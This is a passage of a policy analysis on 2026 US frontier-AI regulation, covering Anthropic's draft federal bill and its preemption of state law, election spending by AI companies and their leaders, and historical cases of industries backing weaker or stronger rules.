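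The one-sided instruction may matter less than Calvin feared, because a judge who had already found that a catastrophe was imminent would know it would be harmful. The burden of proof is a more serious problem, because switching off a popular model does immediate and visible damage, while evidence about a future disaster is usually uncertain and comes mostly from the developer or an evaluator it pays.

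Cimino said that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in emergencies, as they can over workplace or chemical dangers, and that the bar should not be "so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz replied that the workplace law lets a court issue a temporary order without notice, and that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He preferred that the government stop the model first and the company then challenge the decision. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to that, since Commerce could issue an emergency order itself and courts would review it afterwards.

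The threshold limits only the government's power to block a model, and the draft would still require tests, reports and outside evaluation. Cimino also said that the draft left companies' liability in place. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) therefore overstated the limit when it wrote that the government could not regulate a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The article correctly objected, however, that the draft would not allow a suspension over harms such as large-scale fraud.

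### The draft against Anthropic's own condition

Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft failed the test Anthropic had set in June. He had an obvious interest, since the bill would override most of his law, but the texts of the framework and the draft support his argument.

The federal regime would be weaker than the strongest measures in the framework. Commerce could block a model on fewer grounds. A developer that skipped its evaluation would break the law, but Commerce could block its next model only if the risk was also imminent. The bill also does not require evaluators to be licensed, a step that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called "the bare minimum". He expected evaluators to compete by offering laboratories the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Anthropic had described this practice, evaluator shopping, four months earlier.

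Anthropic can answer that it proposed licensing and the blocking powers only as possibilities, and that its framework expressly allowed a lighter start. This fairly defends the claim that the draft "represents the proposals", but it does not show that the draft met the framework's condition on state law, which referred to the strongest measures as a whole. The framework allowed a light federal law as long as states kept their powers, but the draft would have taken some of those powers away.

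Much of the override is as narrow as Anthropic had promised. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the override leaves child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. Cimino said it preserved whistleblower protections and liability under state common law, and that ambiguous language favoured the states. The subjects it takes from the states are close to those in the FRONTIER Act.

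The clause on suspending models is different, and Hashim noted that the FRONTIER Act has nothing like it. Calvin read it as preventing states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model's development, release or internal use to protect people from an imminent catastrophe. Eight states were suing OpenAI at the time, and according to Mowshowitz they wanted it to stop testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. If Calvin was right, a state court might have lost the power to grant such a request in the emergencies where it mattered most. Anthropic had written in June that federal law should not displace state claims outside the functions Congress had expressly taken over. Listing suspension as one of those functions might technically be consistent with that statement, but only once the federal power was strong enough to replace the state one.

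The draft would also have left a gap between federal and state regulation. Commerce could not have set standards for evaluators, according to Hashim, and states could no longer have regulated outside evaluation of catastrophic risk, so only a new act of Congress could have improved the evaluators' work.

Within days Anthropic partly conceded the point. Cimino said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it to match the framework's aims. He mentioned the states' role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a laboratory can shut down a model.

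### Fear of the executive and its limits

Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, but he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave Commerce almost no power to make rules and much less power to act in an emergency. He preferred the draft's provisions on evaluators' access to information and their continuing work at a company. He also argued that new bills ought to go further because politics had moved toward safety since July.

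Bullock also gave the most sympathetic explanation for the weaker clauses, which is that someone who cares about safety might still limit rulemaking and emergency powers because a president could easily use them against a company he disliked. This explanation fits the June suspension well. Anthropic's framework had already mentioned courts and limited discretion before the order, but the draft added the requirement of imminence, the instruction not to defer to Commerce and the ban on action by other agencies, each of which makes it harder for the executive to stop a model.

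However, the draft offers little protection against a repeat of the June order. That order came from Commerce, so a ban on action by other agencies would not have prevented it. Cimino also said the bill left in place export controls, the powers Commerce had used. At most, the bill would have given the government a formal procedure and made bypassing it harder to justify.

Fear of the Trump administration also explains the federal clauses much better than the state clauses. California and New York did not switch off Anthropic's models. A company that distrusted the president would have had good reason to leave state regulators and courts as much power as possible, in case the federal government used its authority badly or not at all.

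Cimino also defended the override on the grounds that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a safety law that did not constrain state or federal regulation. Republicans still controlled Congress, so this was a realistic view of what could pass. But Mowshowitz objected that lawmakers learn from a draft what a company is asking for, and that Anthropic had conceded the point before bargaining began. He saw the bill as an attempt to override state law before the November election changed Congress.

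The draft fits the forestalling hypothesis better than Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 does. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, the stricter California bill had already failed. In October 2026 the FRONTIER Act was before the House, state rules were getting stronger, and Anthropic was circulating a draft with weaker enforcement and a ceiling. Hashim warned that the draft could block stronger regulation later. Cimino's explanation that policymakers had asked to see the framework as a bill is plausible, but Anthropic still chose how to write the clauses.

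The draft does not show that Anthropic opposed the FRONTIER Act, which would also have overridden state law. Evidence about Anthropic's position on other federal bills is thin. Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report from July that disagreements with Anthropic had delayed a Senate bill by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The dispute was apparently about whether Commerce should be able to seek injunctions, but the account leaves unclear which side Anthropic took, which would be important evidence.

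### The November proposal

On 30 November Dario Amodei published five legislative principles that went well beyond the October draft. According to InfoCom's Greek-language report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wanted government agencies or licensed outsiders to run mandatory tests. The government could block a model's training or release if its capabilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safety. Federal law would be a floor that states could exceed, and companies that followed it could still face lawsuits for harm. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quoted Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who wanted a ban on AI too powerful to control. Amodei rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

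The floor answers the question about state law that Anthropic left open when it endorsed SB 53. But Amodei announced it after the backlash, after Democrats had won both houses, and 11 days after Trahan outlined a bill with a floor. A permanent ceiling had become much harder to obtain, so Anthropic gave up less by dropping it than it would have in October. However, Anthropic had put its conditions on overriding state law in writing in June, when Republicans controlled Congress. The revised draft bill would be a better test of its position than either statement, especially if it dropped the clause on suspending models.

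Amodei has also proposed stricter rules than Anthropic follows itself. He suggested that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, while Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. The company has also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it asked California to require what the company already did, but it now wants Congress to impose a wait at least four times as long as its own.

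## Election money from AI companies and their leaders

Amodei's November principles and OpenAI's September proposals cost the two companies little to publish. Election spending costs more, and US law makes much of it public. In the 2025–2026 cycle, two opposing networks of political committees spent a combined total of more than $110 million. OpenAI's president was among the main funders of the network that favours light regulation, and Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit at the centre of the rival network.

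Both networks rely on super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on advertising about candidates as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates' campaigns. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but the networks also include nonprofits, which can keep their donors secret.

### Who funded the committees

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
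| Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | 22 August 2025 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | 12 September 2025 |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | 11 February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | 12 February 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million | April–June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | 21 July 2026 |
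| Meta | Its own state-level committees | $65 million | Plans announced by February 2026 |

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support candidates of either party who want a single national approach to AI regulation. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows $50.1 million in contributions by the end of 2025. Half came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and almost all the rest came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Andreessen Horowitz's two founders gave another $25 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed.

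Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies but does not train frontier models, and not all of its political giving is related to AI. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* put the total at $115.5 million or more, of which $47.5 million went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

Leading the Future also claimed more money than its filings show. It told NOTUS (2026) that its network had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the super PAC reported receipts of $50.3 million. Affiliated groups probably raised some of the difference, and the total may have included pledges. The Brockmans apparently left one of these pledges unpaid. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 1 October 2026) reported that Brockman had told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million.

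The rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, finances three super PACs. Its leader, Brad Carson, also heads ARI, the group that called for a federal floor. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported at the end of June that Anthropic had given $20 million, or no more than a quarter of the total. Amodei's $1 million went directly to a super PAC, as did smaller gifts from Anthropic staff.

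The identities of most other donors are unknown. Jobs and Democracy, the network's super PAC for Democratic candidates, had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) attributes about $15.4 million of that to Public First Action. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* noted the irony that a group campaigning for transparency hides its funders. Leading the Future names the donors to its super PAC, but it also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that a watchdog has also accused Leading the Future of breaking disclosure rules by routing more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations.

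Meta created its own committees for state elections. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported plans for $45 million through the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million through a California committee. An unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, listed both committees as dormant in June. It counted $1.9 million in spending by Meta's committees, including others active in Texas and Illinois. That is about 3% of the planned $65 million.

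### The limits on Anthropic's donations

Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its first gift to influence elections, though many news reports assumed the money would pay for election advertising. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that neither organization disclosed the restriction until Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. The restriction may therefore reflect legal caution more than a wish to stay out of elections. The same restriction applies to the second $20 million.

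Restricted money can still help a group spend more on elections. Tax rules bar this type of nonprofit from making election work its primary activity, which lawyers have typically read as a limit of just under half its spending. Under that reading, a group with $40 million from anonymous donors could spend almost $20 million on elections. If a company then gives $40 million for public education only, the limit rises to almost $40 million, all of which can come from the anonymous donors. The actual limit may be lower, but the company's gift would still raise it without paying for any election advertising.

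Education is also hard to distinguish from campaigning. Public First Action ran advertisements saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and urging voters to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisements did not tell anyone how to vote, so they did not necessarily count as political activity.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. In November 2025, while the bill was still awaiting Governor Hochul's decision, Leading the Future announced that it would oppose him. His main opponent was Micah Lasher, Hochul's former policy director. Hochul endorsed Lasher, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed him with at least $10 million.

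The advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir, taking donations from its employees, and accepting help from rival super PACs, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. None of these charges concerned his AI bill. The Palantir charge was also odd because Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was among the network's donors. The approach fits the strategy the Los Angeles Times had described, in which the group's advertisements would discuss whatever moved voters and might not mention AI.

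Transformer compared the campaign against Bores to Fairshake's in 2024, when the crypto group spent more than $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and warn other politicians. On this interpretation, Leading the Future was trying to deter legislators from sponsoring AI bills. Think Big, Leading the Future's super PAC for Democratic races, opposed no candidate except Bores, and 43% of its spending went toward opposing him.

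| Super PAC | Position on Bores | Reported by 4 June | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against | $4.2 million | $8.2 million |
| Jobs and Democracy (Public First) | For | $3.0 million | $15.0 million |
| You Can Push Back (funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen) | For | $1.9 million | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC (funded by AI workers and others) | For | $0.6 million | $2.5 million |

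The groups supporting Bores spent about two and a half times as much as Think Big. The figures come from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), its other tracker pages and its report on the result. Employees of AI companies also gave more than $450,000 directly to his campaign.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 34%, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. The result is hard to attribute to either side's money. Bores trailed by nine points in April polling and was within four points in May, sometimes ahead. About three-quarters of the money for him appeared in filings after 4 June, and he lost by about the margin the less favourable May polls had shown. The late money may have made no difference, or it may have offset the attacks, which also intensified in June. Bores had started as an underdog, and his chance of winning on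 the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the eve of the vote.

If the spending was meant to warn other politicians, the results were mixed. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take cues from either AI company with an interest in the seat, and he had already promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres. Public First Action reported raising $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organizers attributed partly to a backlash against the industry's spending.

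Leading the Future then became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. One exception was the $4.8 million that a new committee closely linked to Leading the Future put into the campaign of Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina.

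After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that Public First said it had spent over $63 million. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, many of them in safe seats, as did ten of Public First's 17. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Sherrod Brown, the target of the 2024 crypto campaign, also returned to the Senate.

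### What the filings leave out

FEC reports identify donors and the candidates that advertisements supported or opposed, but they do not show which law a donor wanted. A donor to Leading the Future might dislike all AI regulation, prefer one national rule or want something else that its candidates support.

Reports of direct lobbying are more closely tied to legislation but have a similar gap. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, companies file quarterly reports that list the issues and bills they lobbied on, the institutions they contacted and an estimate of their total spending. They don't have to say whether they supported a bill or divide the total among bills. If one developer lobbied for three months to strengthen the audit clause of the FRONTIER Act and another lobbied to remove it, the two could file identical reports. The size of the total is therefore not evidence of whether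 a developer supports or opposes regulation.

The federal reports also exclude lobbying of state governments, so evidence of who asked legislators to remove the outside-evaluator duties from SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have to come from the states' own disclosures or from the people involved.

Trade associations make a company's position even harder to identify. Google signed the EU code of practice in July 2025, four months after CCIA, a trade association it belongs to, objected to the external risk assessments in a draft. Google may have disagreed with CCIA, been one of many members with a say in its position, or preferred to let it make the unpopular argument. Google's dues helped pay for CCIA's work in any case, but outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right unless Google or CCIA reveals how the association reached its position.

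An association's opposition is weak evidence about any one member. When a company publicly contradicts its allies while a bill is pending, as Anthropic did over SB 53, that is much better evidence, because the company risks losing their support.

### Which developers' money matched their statements

The public record isn't enough to judge Google or xAI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a conventional corporate PAC that gives to both parties, and Google employees had given Bores $73,800 by early June, but neither fact shows what the company wants from a given law. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, put more than $445 million into the election, several times what the two AI networks spent together. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about $224 million of it supported Republicans in Texas. Musk agreed with Amodei's September call to slow AI development,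 but he also funded the party of a president who rejects new AI rules. He has many other political interests, so the spending can't be read as a position on AI.

Meta's election money did not contradict any endorsement, since the company had refused to sign the EU code and had not backed the state frontier laws. The difference between its plans and its spending may also matter, because a legislator who knows that a company has set aside $20 million for California's elections may hesitate to sponsor a bill it dislikes, even if the company never spends the money. That would be forestalling by threat rather than by accepting milder rules. It is unknown whether Meta's announcement changed any legislator's behaviour.

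OpenAI's position is the hardest to interpret. The company says it is staying out of the midterms, and the Brockmans gave in a "personal capacity". There is some basis for separating their giving from the company's position, because OpenAI's staff were divided. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* counted 21 contributions to Bores from OpenAI employees, worth $57,500, by early June. But Greg Brockman, as president and co-founder, has far more influence over company policy than the employees who gave to Bores. The lack of corporate money is also weak evidence of neutrality, since any developer with federal contracts is barred from giving to a super PAC.

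The Brockmans' gift was consistent with OpenAI's position at the time. A month earlier, the company had asked California to accept voluntary agreements in place of state requirements. By July 2026, the company's position no longer matched the spending that the gift supported. OpenAI praised New York's law three weeks after the law's author, Bores, lost a primary in which the network Brockman had helped fund spent $8.2 million against him.

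On federal override, though, the spending was still consistent with OpenAI's statements. According to Common Dreams, Build American AI opposed state-level regulation and urged Congress to adopt the White House framework, which would override state AI laws. OpenAI had also asked for an override, but only alongside a comprehensive federal law. The spending therefore fits the view that OpenAI's leaders cared more about a national ceiling than about the state laws they endorsed. That inference rests on one executive, and other leaders at OpenAI may have disagreed with him.

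Brockman decided not to give again three weeks after OpenAI had urged states to "raise the bar" until Congress acted. The decision brought his giving closer to the company's new position, but it doesn't show that he had changed his mind about regulation. The Next Web's report quotes the phrase "so much of a distraction", which suggests the controversy had become a nuisance.

Anthropic's political spending matched its public statements most closely. When it announced the first donation, Anthropic (2026) listed the policies that Public First Action would pursue, including opposition to overriding state law "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". A company that wanted a weak federal ceiling would have had little reason to give $40 million to a group that opposes one. Anthropic also formed a conventional PAC in April 2026. Employees fund it voluntarily, and it can give to candidates of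 both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) noted that many large corporations use such committees to support candidates aligned with their business interests.

The donations could also have served Anthropic's commercial interests. The company denied this, writing that good governance would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less" and that transparency rules should cover only developers of the most powerful models. Such rules would spare start-ups, but they might still burden Anthropic's main competitors, the other developers of the most powerful models, more than Anthropic itself. The donations also brought Anthropic publicity, and for about two months it benefited from a mistaken belief that it was funding efforts to counter its rival's super PAC.

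These donations count against forestalling, but they do not show whether Anthropic sincerely wanted regulation or sought an advantage over its rivals, since either motive might have led to them. The draft bill that Anthropic was circulating by October, three months after the second donation, complicates even the case against forestalling. It contained a federal ceiling of the kind that Carson, who leads the group Anthropic was funding, had called a "generational mistake".

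## What happened when other industries backed weaker rules

The frontier AI laws are too new to show whether a modest rule prevents a stricter one. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the first Illinois audits are not due until 2028. Other industries have longer records, and researchers have directly tested parts of the forestalling argument, mostly by studying environmental rules.

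### Experiments and emissions data

For forestalling to work, the threat of regulation has to make firms act, and their action has to make other people less keen on regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz of Stanford University, tested the second condition with survey experiments on voters, activists and government officials. It found that when companies adopted fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes, all three groups were less inclined to seek much stricter government rules.

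The result for officials matters most for AI, because officials decide which bills become law. In August 2025, OpenAI made a similar offer when it asked Governor Newsom to accept its existing commitments in place of new state duties. He signed SB 53 without the general exemption, so the offer did not have the effect the experiments would predict, at least on him.

Few studies have asked this question. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* calls the Stanford work, which covered six environmental issues, a notable exception in a field that had mostly ignored how corporate programmes change voters' preferences. The experiments also tested voluntary programmes, and a weak law could have a larger or smaller effect. The effect could be larger because a law covers the whole industry, and the programmes reduced demand for regulation most when they did the same. It could be smaller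 because a law also leaves behind an agency, regular reports and a sponsor who may want to return to the subject. Survey respondents also don't have to answer critics of the programme or react to an accident. California passed more AI laws within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, despite any reassurance SB 53 had given.

Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation makes firms act, using data on releases of toxic chemicals. They could not observe the threat, so they used growth in conservation group membership as a proxy, reasoning that more members make it easier to campaign for a law. Firms cut their toxic releases as the threat grew.

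However, membership in conservation groups may measure more than the threat of a law. Members may also complain to the local factory, avoid its products or refuse to work there, and a company might clean up for any of those reasons. The finding is also about pollution, and it does not show that the cleanup prevented any law. OpenAI's record is consistent with the finding, since the company asked for more regulation as political pressure increased, but a company that gave in to pressure without hoping to prevent a law would have done the same.

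### Virginia's privacy law

California passed broad privacy laws in 2018 and 2020. They let people use a browser setting to tell every website not to sell their data, let them sue over some security failures, and created an agency to enforce the rules. According to The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* (2021), technology companies responded by promoting milder laws in other states.

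Their two main demands were that tracking stay on unless consumers opted out and that consumers not be able to sue. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act, passed in March 2021, met both. Issue One (2023), a political reform group, reports that an Amazon lobbyist drafted the bill, and The Markup cites a report that Microsoft also contributed to it. A Reuters investigation by Dastin, Kirkham and Kalra found that Amazon had increased its political donations in Virginia tenfold in the years before the vote.

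Virginia's privacy bill met little resistance. Gray, Sanderson and Adams report in *Emerging Patchwork or Laboratories of Democracy?* that the House passed its version 89 to 9 and the Senate passed its own 36 to 0. Morning Consult's *Virginia’s Privacy Bill Could Be the Blueprint* reported that industry representatives credited the bill's quick progress mainly to the lack of debate over a right to sue.

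The law's supporters hoped other states would copy it. Its Senate sponsor, Dave Marsden, thought it was simpler and shorter than earlier models and "might be one that people use", according to Government Technology's *Virginia Data Protection Proposal Will Land on Governor's Desk*. By April 2021, The Markup had found privacy bills in 20 states, 14 of which used the same framework as Virginia's law or a weaker one.

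Connecticut is one example of how the text spread. Bob Duff, the state Senate's majority leader, introduced a bill in 2020 that would have given consumers a right to sue. It failed, as did a second version in 2021. Legislators then turned to another bill, for which one senator said staff "took the Virginia language and applied Connecticut terminology". A committee approved it unanimously. Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft had together spent about $619,000 on lobbying in the state, on all subjects, since January 2019.

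The sponsors of bills in Illinois and Kentucky told The Markup that they had not consulted the industry. They had looked at what other states were doing, and their bills came out much like Virginia's. A weak law can therefore displace a stronger one even where no company lobbied for it, because legislators with small staffs copy existing laws. New York's governor similarly used SB 53 as a model, although her own legislature had already passed something stricter.

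The case for forestalling is weaker than it looks from these numbers, because strict bills were already failing. Duff's first bill died a year before Virginia acted. In North Dakota, a bill that would have required companies to get consent before selling data lost 75 to 19 after a hearing where only opponents from industry testified. Some companies rejected even the mild version. An Oklahoma legislator replaced his strict bill with one modelled on Virginia's, and it still died without a Senate hearing. Virginia's law probably had less effect on whether strict bills failed than on what legislators passed afterwards.

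The Markup's survey ended a month after Virginia's law passed, so it shows how fast the model spread but not how long it lasted. Issue One later concluded that weak state laws still left children open to profiling and let data brokers sell sensitive information abroad. But Maryland departed from the model with its Online Data Privacy Act of 2024, which bans the sale of sensitive data that Virginia allows with consent.

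The comparison with AI is limited in two ways. A company wrote Virginia's bill, whereas most of the industry opposed SB 53, which came from a senator who had tried to pass a stricter law. There is also much better evidence of motive in the privacy case. Dastin and colleagues obtained confidential Amazon documents in which staff described their lobbying victories, and counted more than three dozen bills in 25 states that the company had killed or weakened. Similar records from an AI developer would settle much of the argument over the motives for its endorsements.

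### The 2016 reform of US chemical regulation

Companies hoped that mild state privacy laws would lead to a federal law overriding California's. The chemical industry got a federal override of state rules, but the same law also strengthened regulation.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict dangerous chemicals and override state rules when it did so. The EPA restricted very few, and regulating chemicals already on the market became unworkable after 1991. The override therefore had little effect, and some states wrote stricter rules of their own during the 40 years the weak law lasted.

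Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in June 2016. *A More Effective Way to Regulate Chemicals in Commerce*, by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, praises the reform for making it easier for the EPA to require safety tests, confirming the agency's power to ban chemicals and setting deadlines for its work. Companies also pay fees that fund the EPA's reviews. In exchange, the states lost some of their power to regulate chemicals. K&L Gates' *The Most Contentious Issue* (2016) quotes Senator James Inhofe, the Oklahoma Republican who helped negotiate the bill, calling this federal override of state rules "the most important linchpin in the final deal".

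How much a state can still regulate a chemical depends on how far the EPA has progressed in evaluating or regulating it. The rules in this table come from a K&L Gates summary and the American Chemistry Council's *2016 Amendments to TSCA*.

| Situation | What happens to state rules |
|---|---|
| A state restricted the chemical before 22 April 2016, or relies on a law it enacted before 31 August 2003 | The rules survive |
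| The EPA has not taken up the chemical | States can restrict it |
| The EPA is reviewing it as a high priority | States must pause new restrictions |
| The EPA finds no unreasonable risk | States cannot restrict it for the uses and risks that the EPA reviewed |
| The EPA restricts it | States can copy the federal rule, and keep some powers under other laws, such as those on air pollution |

The override could have been broader. Three Democratic senators who sponsored the bill worked to limit its pause on state action before the Senate passed its version, according to Denison (2016), a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund. Senator Barbara Boxer of California, who had often fought Inhofe over environmental policy, told the Senate that the final text was "better than current law" (Congressional Record, 2016).

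Ten years later, campaigners remain ambivalent. Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*, a factsheet updated in March 2026, states that the law "unduly infringed" on state authority, but that states can still lead on many chemicals and perhaps most. The group also expects federal progress to remain slow. Because the law overrides state authority one chemical at a time, a slow EPA leaves more chemicals to the states.

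The FRONTIER Act would instead override state rules all at once on the subjects it covers. Even an override tied to federal action, like the one for chemicals, would leave states less room in AI. Thousands of chemicals are in use, but there are only a few frontier developers, so a federal office could act on all the developers within a year or two.

The chemical law suggests that an industry can accept stronger federal regulation in exchange for an override of state laws, and that the public may gain from the deal. For AI, the terms of a deal would therefore matter more than the fact that developers asked for one. Under the chemical law, for example, when the EPA clears a chemical, states lose the power to restrict it for the reviewed uses, even though no federal restriction replaces theirs. If Congress copied that clause for AI, a favourable federal evaluation of a model could stop a state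 from acting on a danger that the evaluators had underestimated.

### A modest rule that became stricter

In 2004 Colorado voters approved a renewable energy standard, a rule that requires utilities to get some of their electricity from renewable sources. The state's largest utility, Xcel Energy, opposed it. According to Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Xcel then discovered that the rule hurt its biggest competitors more. Those competitors ran older natural gas plants that had long since paid off their construction costs and could sell electricity cheaply but were less efficient. The standard turned their advantage into a handicap, while Xcel easily met its own obligations and gained market share. In 2007 Xcel joined a successful campaign for a stricter standard.

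If Xcel had known in 2004 what it learned from complying, it might have supported the first rule. A modest law can show companies what compliance costs them and their rivals, and some may then want a tougher one. The Illinois audits could have this effect from 2028 if one developer passes easily while another has to rebuild its internal controls.

However, Colorado voters adopted the state's first standard over the utilities' objections, so the case does not show what happens when companies help write the first rule. Kennard also chose the example to illustrate her theory, and other modest rules may have stayed modest for decades.

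### Why some firms want strict rules

Kennard's main evidence comes from a national climate bill that the House of Representatives passed in June 2009. The bill would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The aluminium producer Alcoa was among its most vocal supporters, although smelting uses a great deal of energy. Alcoa had long-term hydroelectric contracts covering nearly 70% of its smelting. Its competitor Noranda had one smelter, in Missouri, which bought electricity from a utility that ran almost entirely on coal. Noranda lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

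In Kennard's model, two firms first lobby a policymaker and then compete for customers. Regulation raises each firm's cost of making a unit, but by different amounts. Suppose the two firms sell the same product at a price of 90 minus their combined output, and have no costs apart from those regulation adds. Without regulation, each sells 30 units at a price of 30 and earns 900.

Now a rule adds 6 to the cost of each unit at the cleaner firm and 21 at its rival. The rival cuts its output to 18 units, the cleaner firm expands to 33, and the price rises to 39. The cleaner firm's profit rises to 1,089, and the rival's falls to 324. If the rule added twice as much to each firm's unit cost, the cleaner firm would earn 1,296. But if the first rule had added only 9 to the rival's unit cost, the cleaner firm would have earned 841, less than it did without regulation. The cleaner firm gains only when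 the rule adds less than half as much to its unit cost as to its rival's.

A firm in this position has a reason to seek strict rules and keep asking for stricter ones, even if it doesn't care about the climate. Alcoa would have benefited from the strong law that a forestaller wants to avoid.

Kennard then examined 8,216 publicly traded US companies. She counted a company as a supporter only if it had both reported lobbying and publicly backed the 2009 bill. She estimated its competitors' costs from the share of those competitors in areas that depended heavily on coal for electricity or had coal reserves. A company whose competitors were one standard deviation more exposed than average was about 70% more likely than usual to lobby for the bill. That would be an increase from, say, 10 companies in 1,000 to 17. Kennard notes that this is only a correlation.

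The climate bill also shows that a draft written by industry isn't always weak. The House modelled it directly on a proposal from the US Climate Action Partnership, a group that Alcoa helped found and that included BP and Duke Energy. Some members expected to gain from strict climate rules, or at least to lose less than their competitors, whereas the companies behind Virginia's draft expected to lose from strict privacy rules. Despite the partnership's support, the bill stalled in the Senate the next year.

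Some of this applies to AI. Anthropic has spent years building the staff and procedures that most of the proposed laws require, so it could plausibly meet them for less than half of what xAI would spend. A gap that large seems less likely between Anthropic and OpenAI. In the two-firm model, regulation can raise the profits of only one firm, though in a larger market several could gain at the expense of the rest.

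The model also assumes that regulation makes each additional unit more expensive. Much of the cost of audits, safety frameworks and incident reports is the same whether a developer has a million customers or a hundred million. These fixed costs reduce a competitor's profit but give it little reason to sell less, unless they cause it to leave the market. Rules that delay releases fit the model better, because a rival that has to postpone a release for two months while it catches up on testing may lose customers to a company that tested during development.

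Kennard's model also implies that helping the less prepared firm comply can lead to weaker regulation, because the better prepared firm then has less to gain from lobbying for regulation. If the government offered every AI developer cheap testing, a mandate would be easier to accept but could lose its most motivated corporate supporter.

When a policymaker sees little value in regulation, its supporters stop spending money on lobbying while its opponents continue. During George W. Bush's presidency, almost all corporate lobbying on the Kyoto climate treaty came from its opponents. Companies that would benefit from strict rules therefore tend to speak up once officials are already inclined to regulate. A developer that supports an AI law late may have accepted that regulation is inevitable, or it may have wanted strict rules all along and seen no point in lobbying for them earlier.
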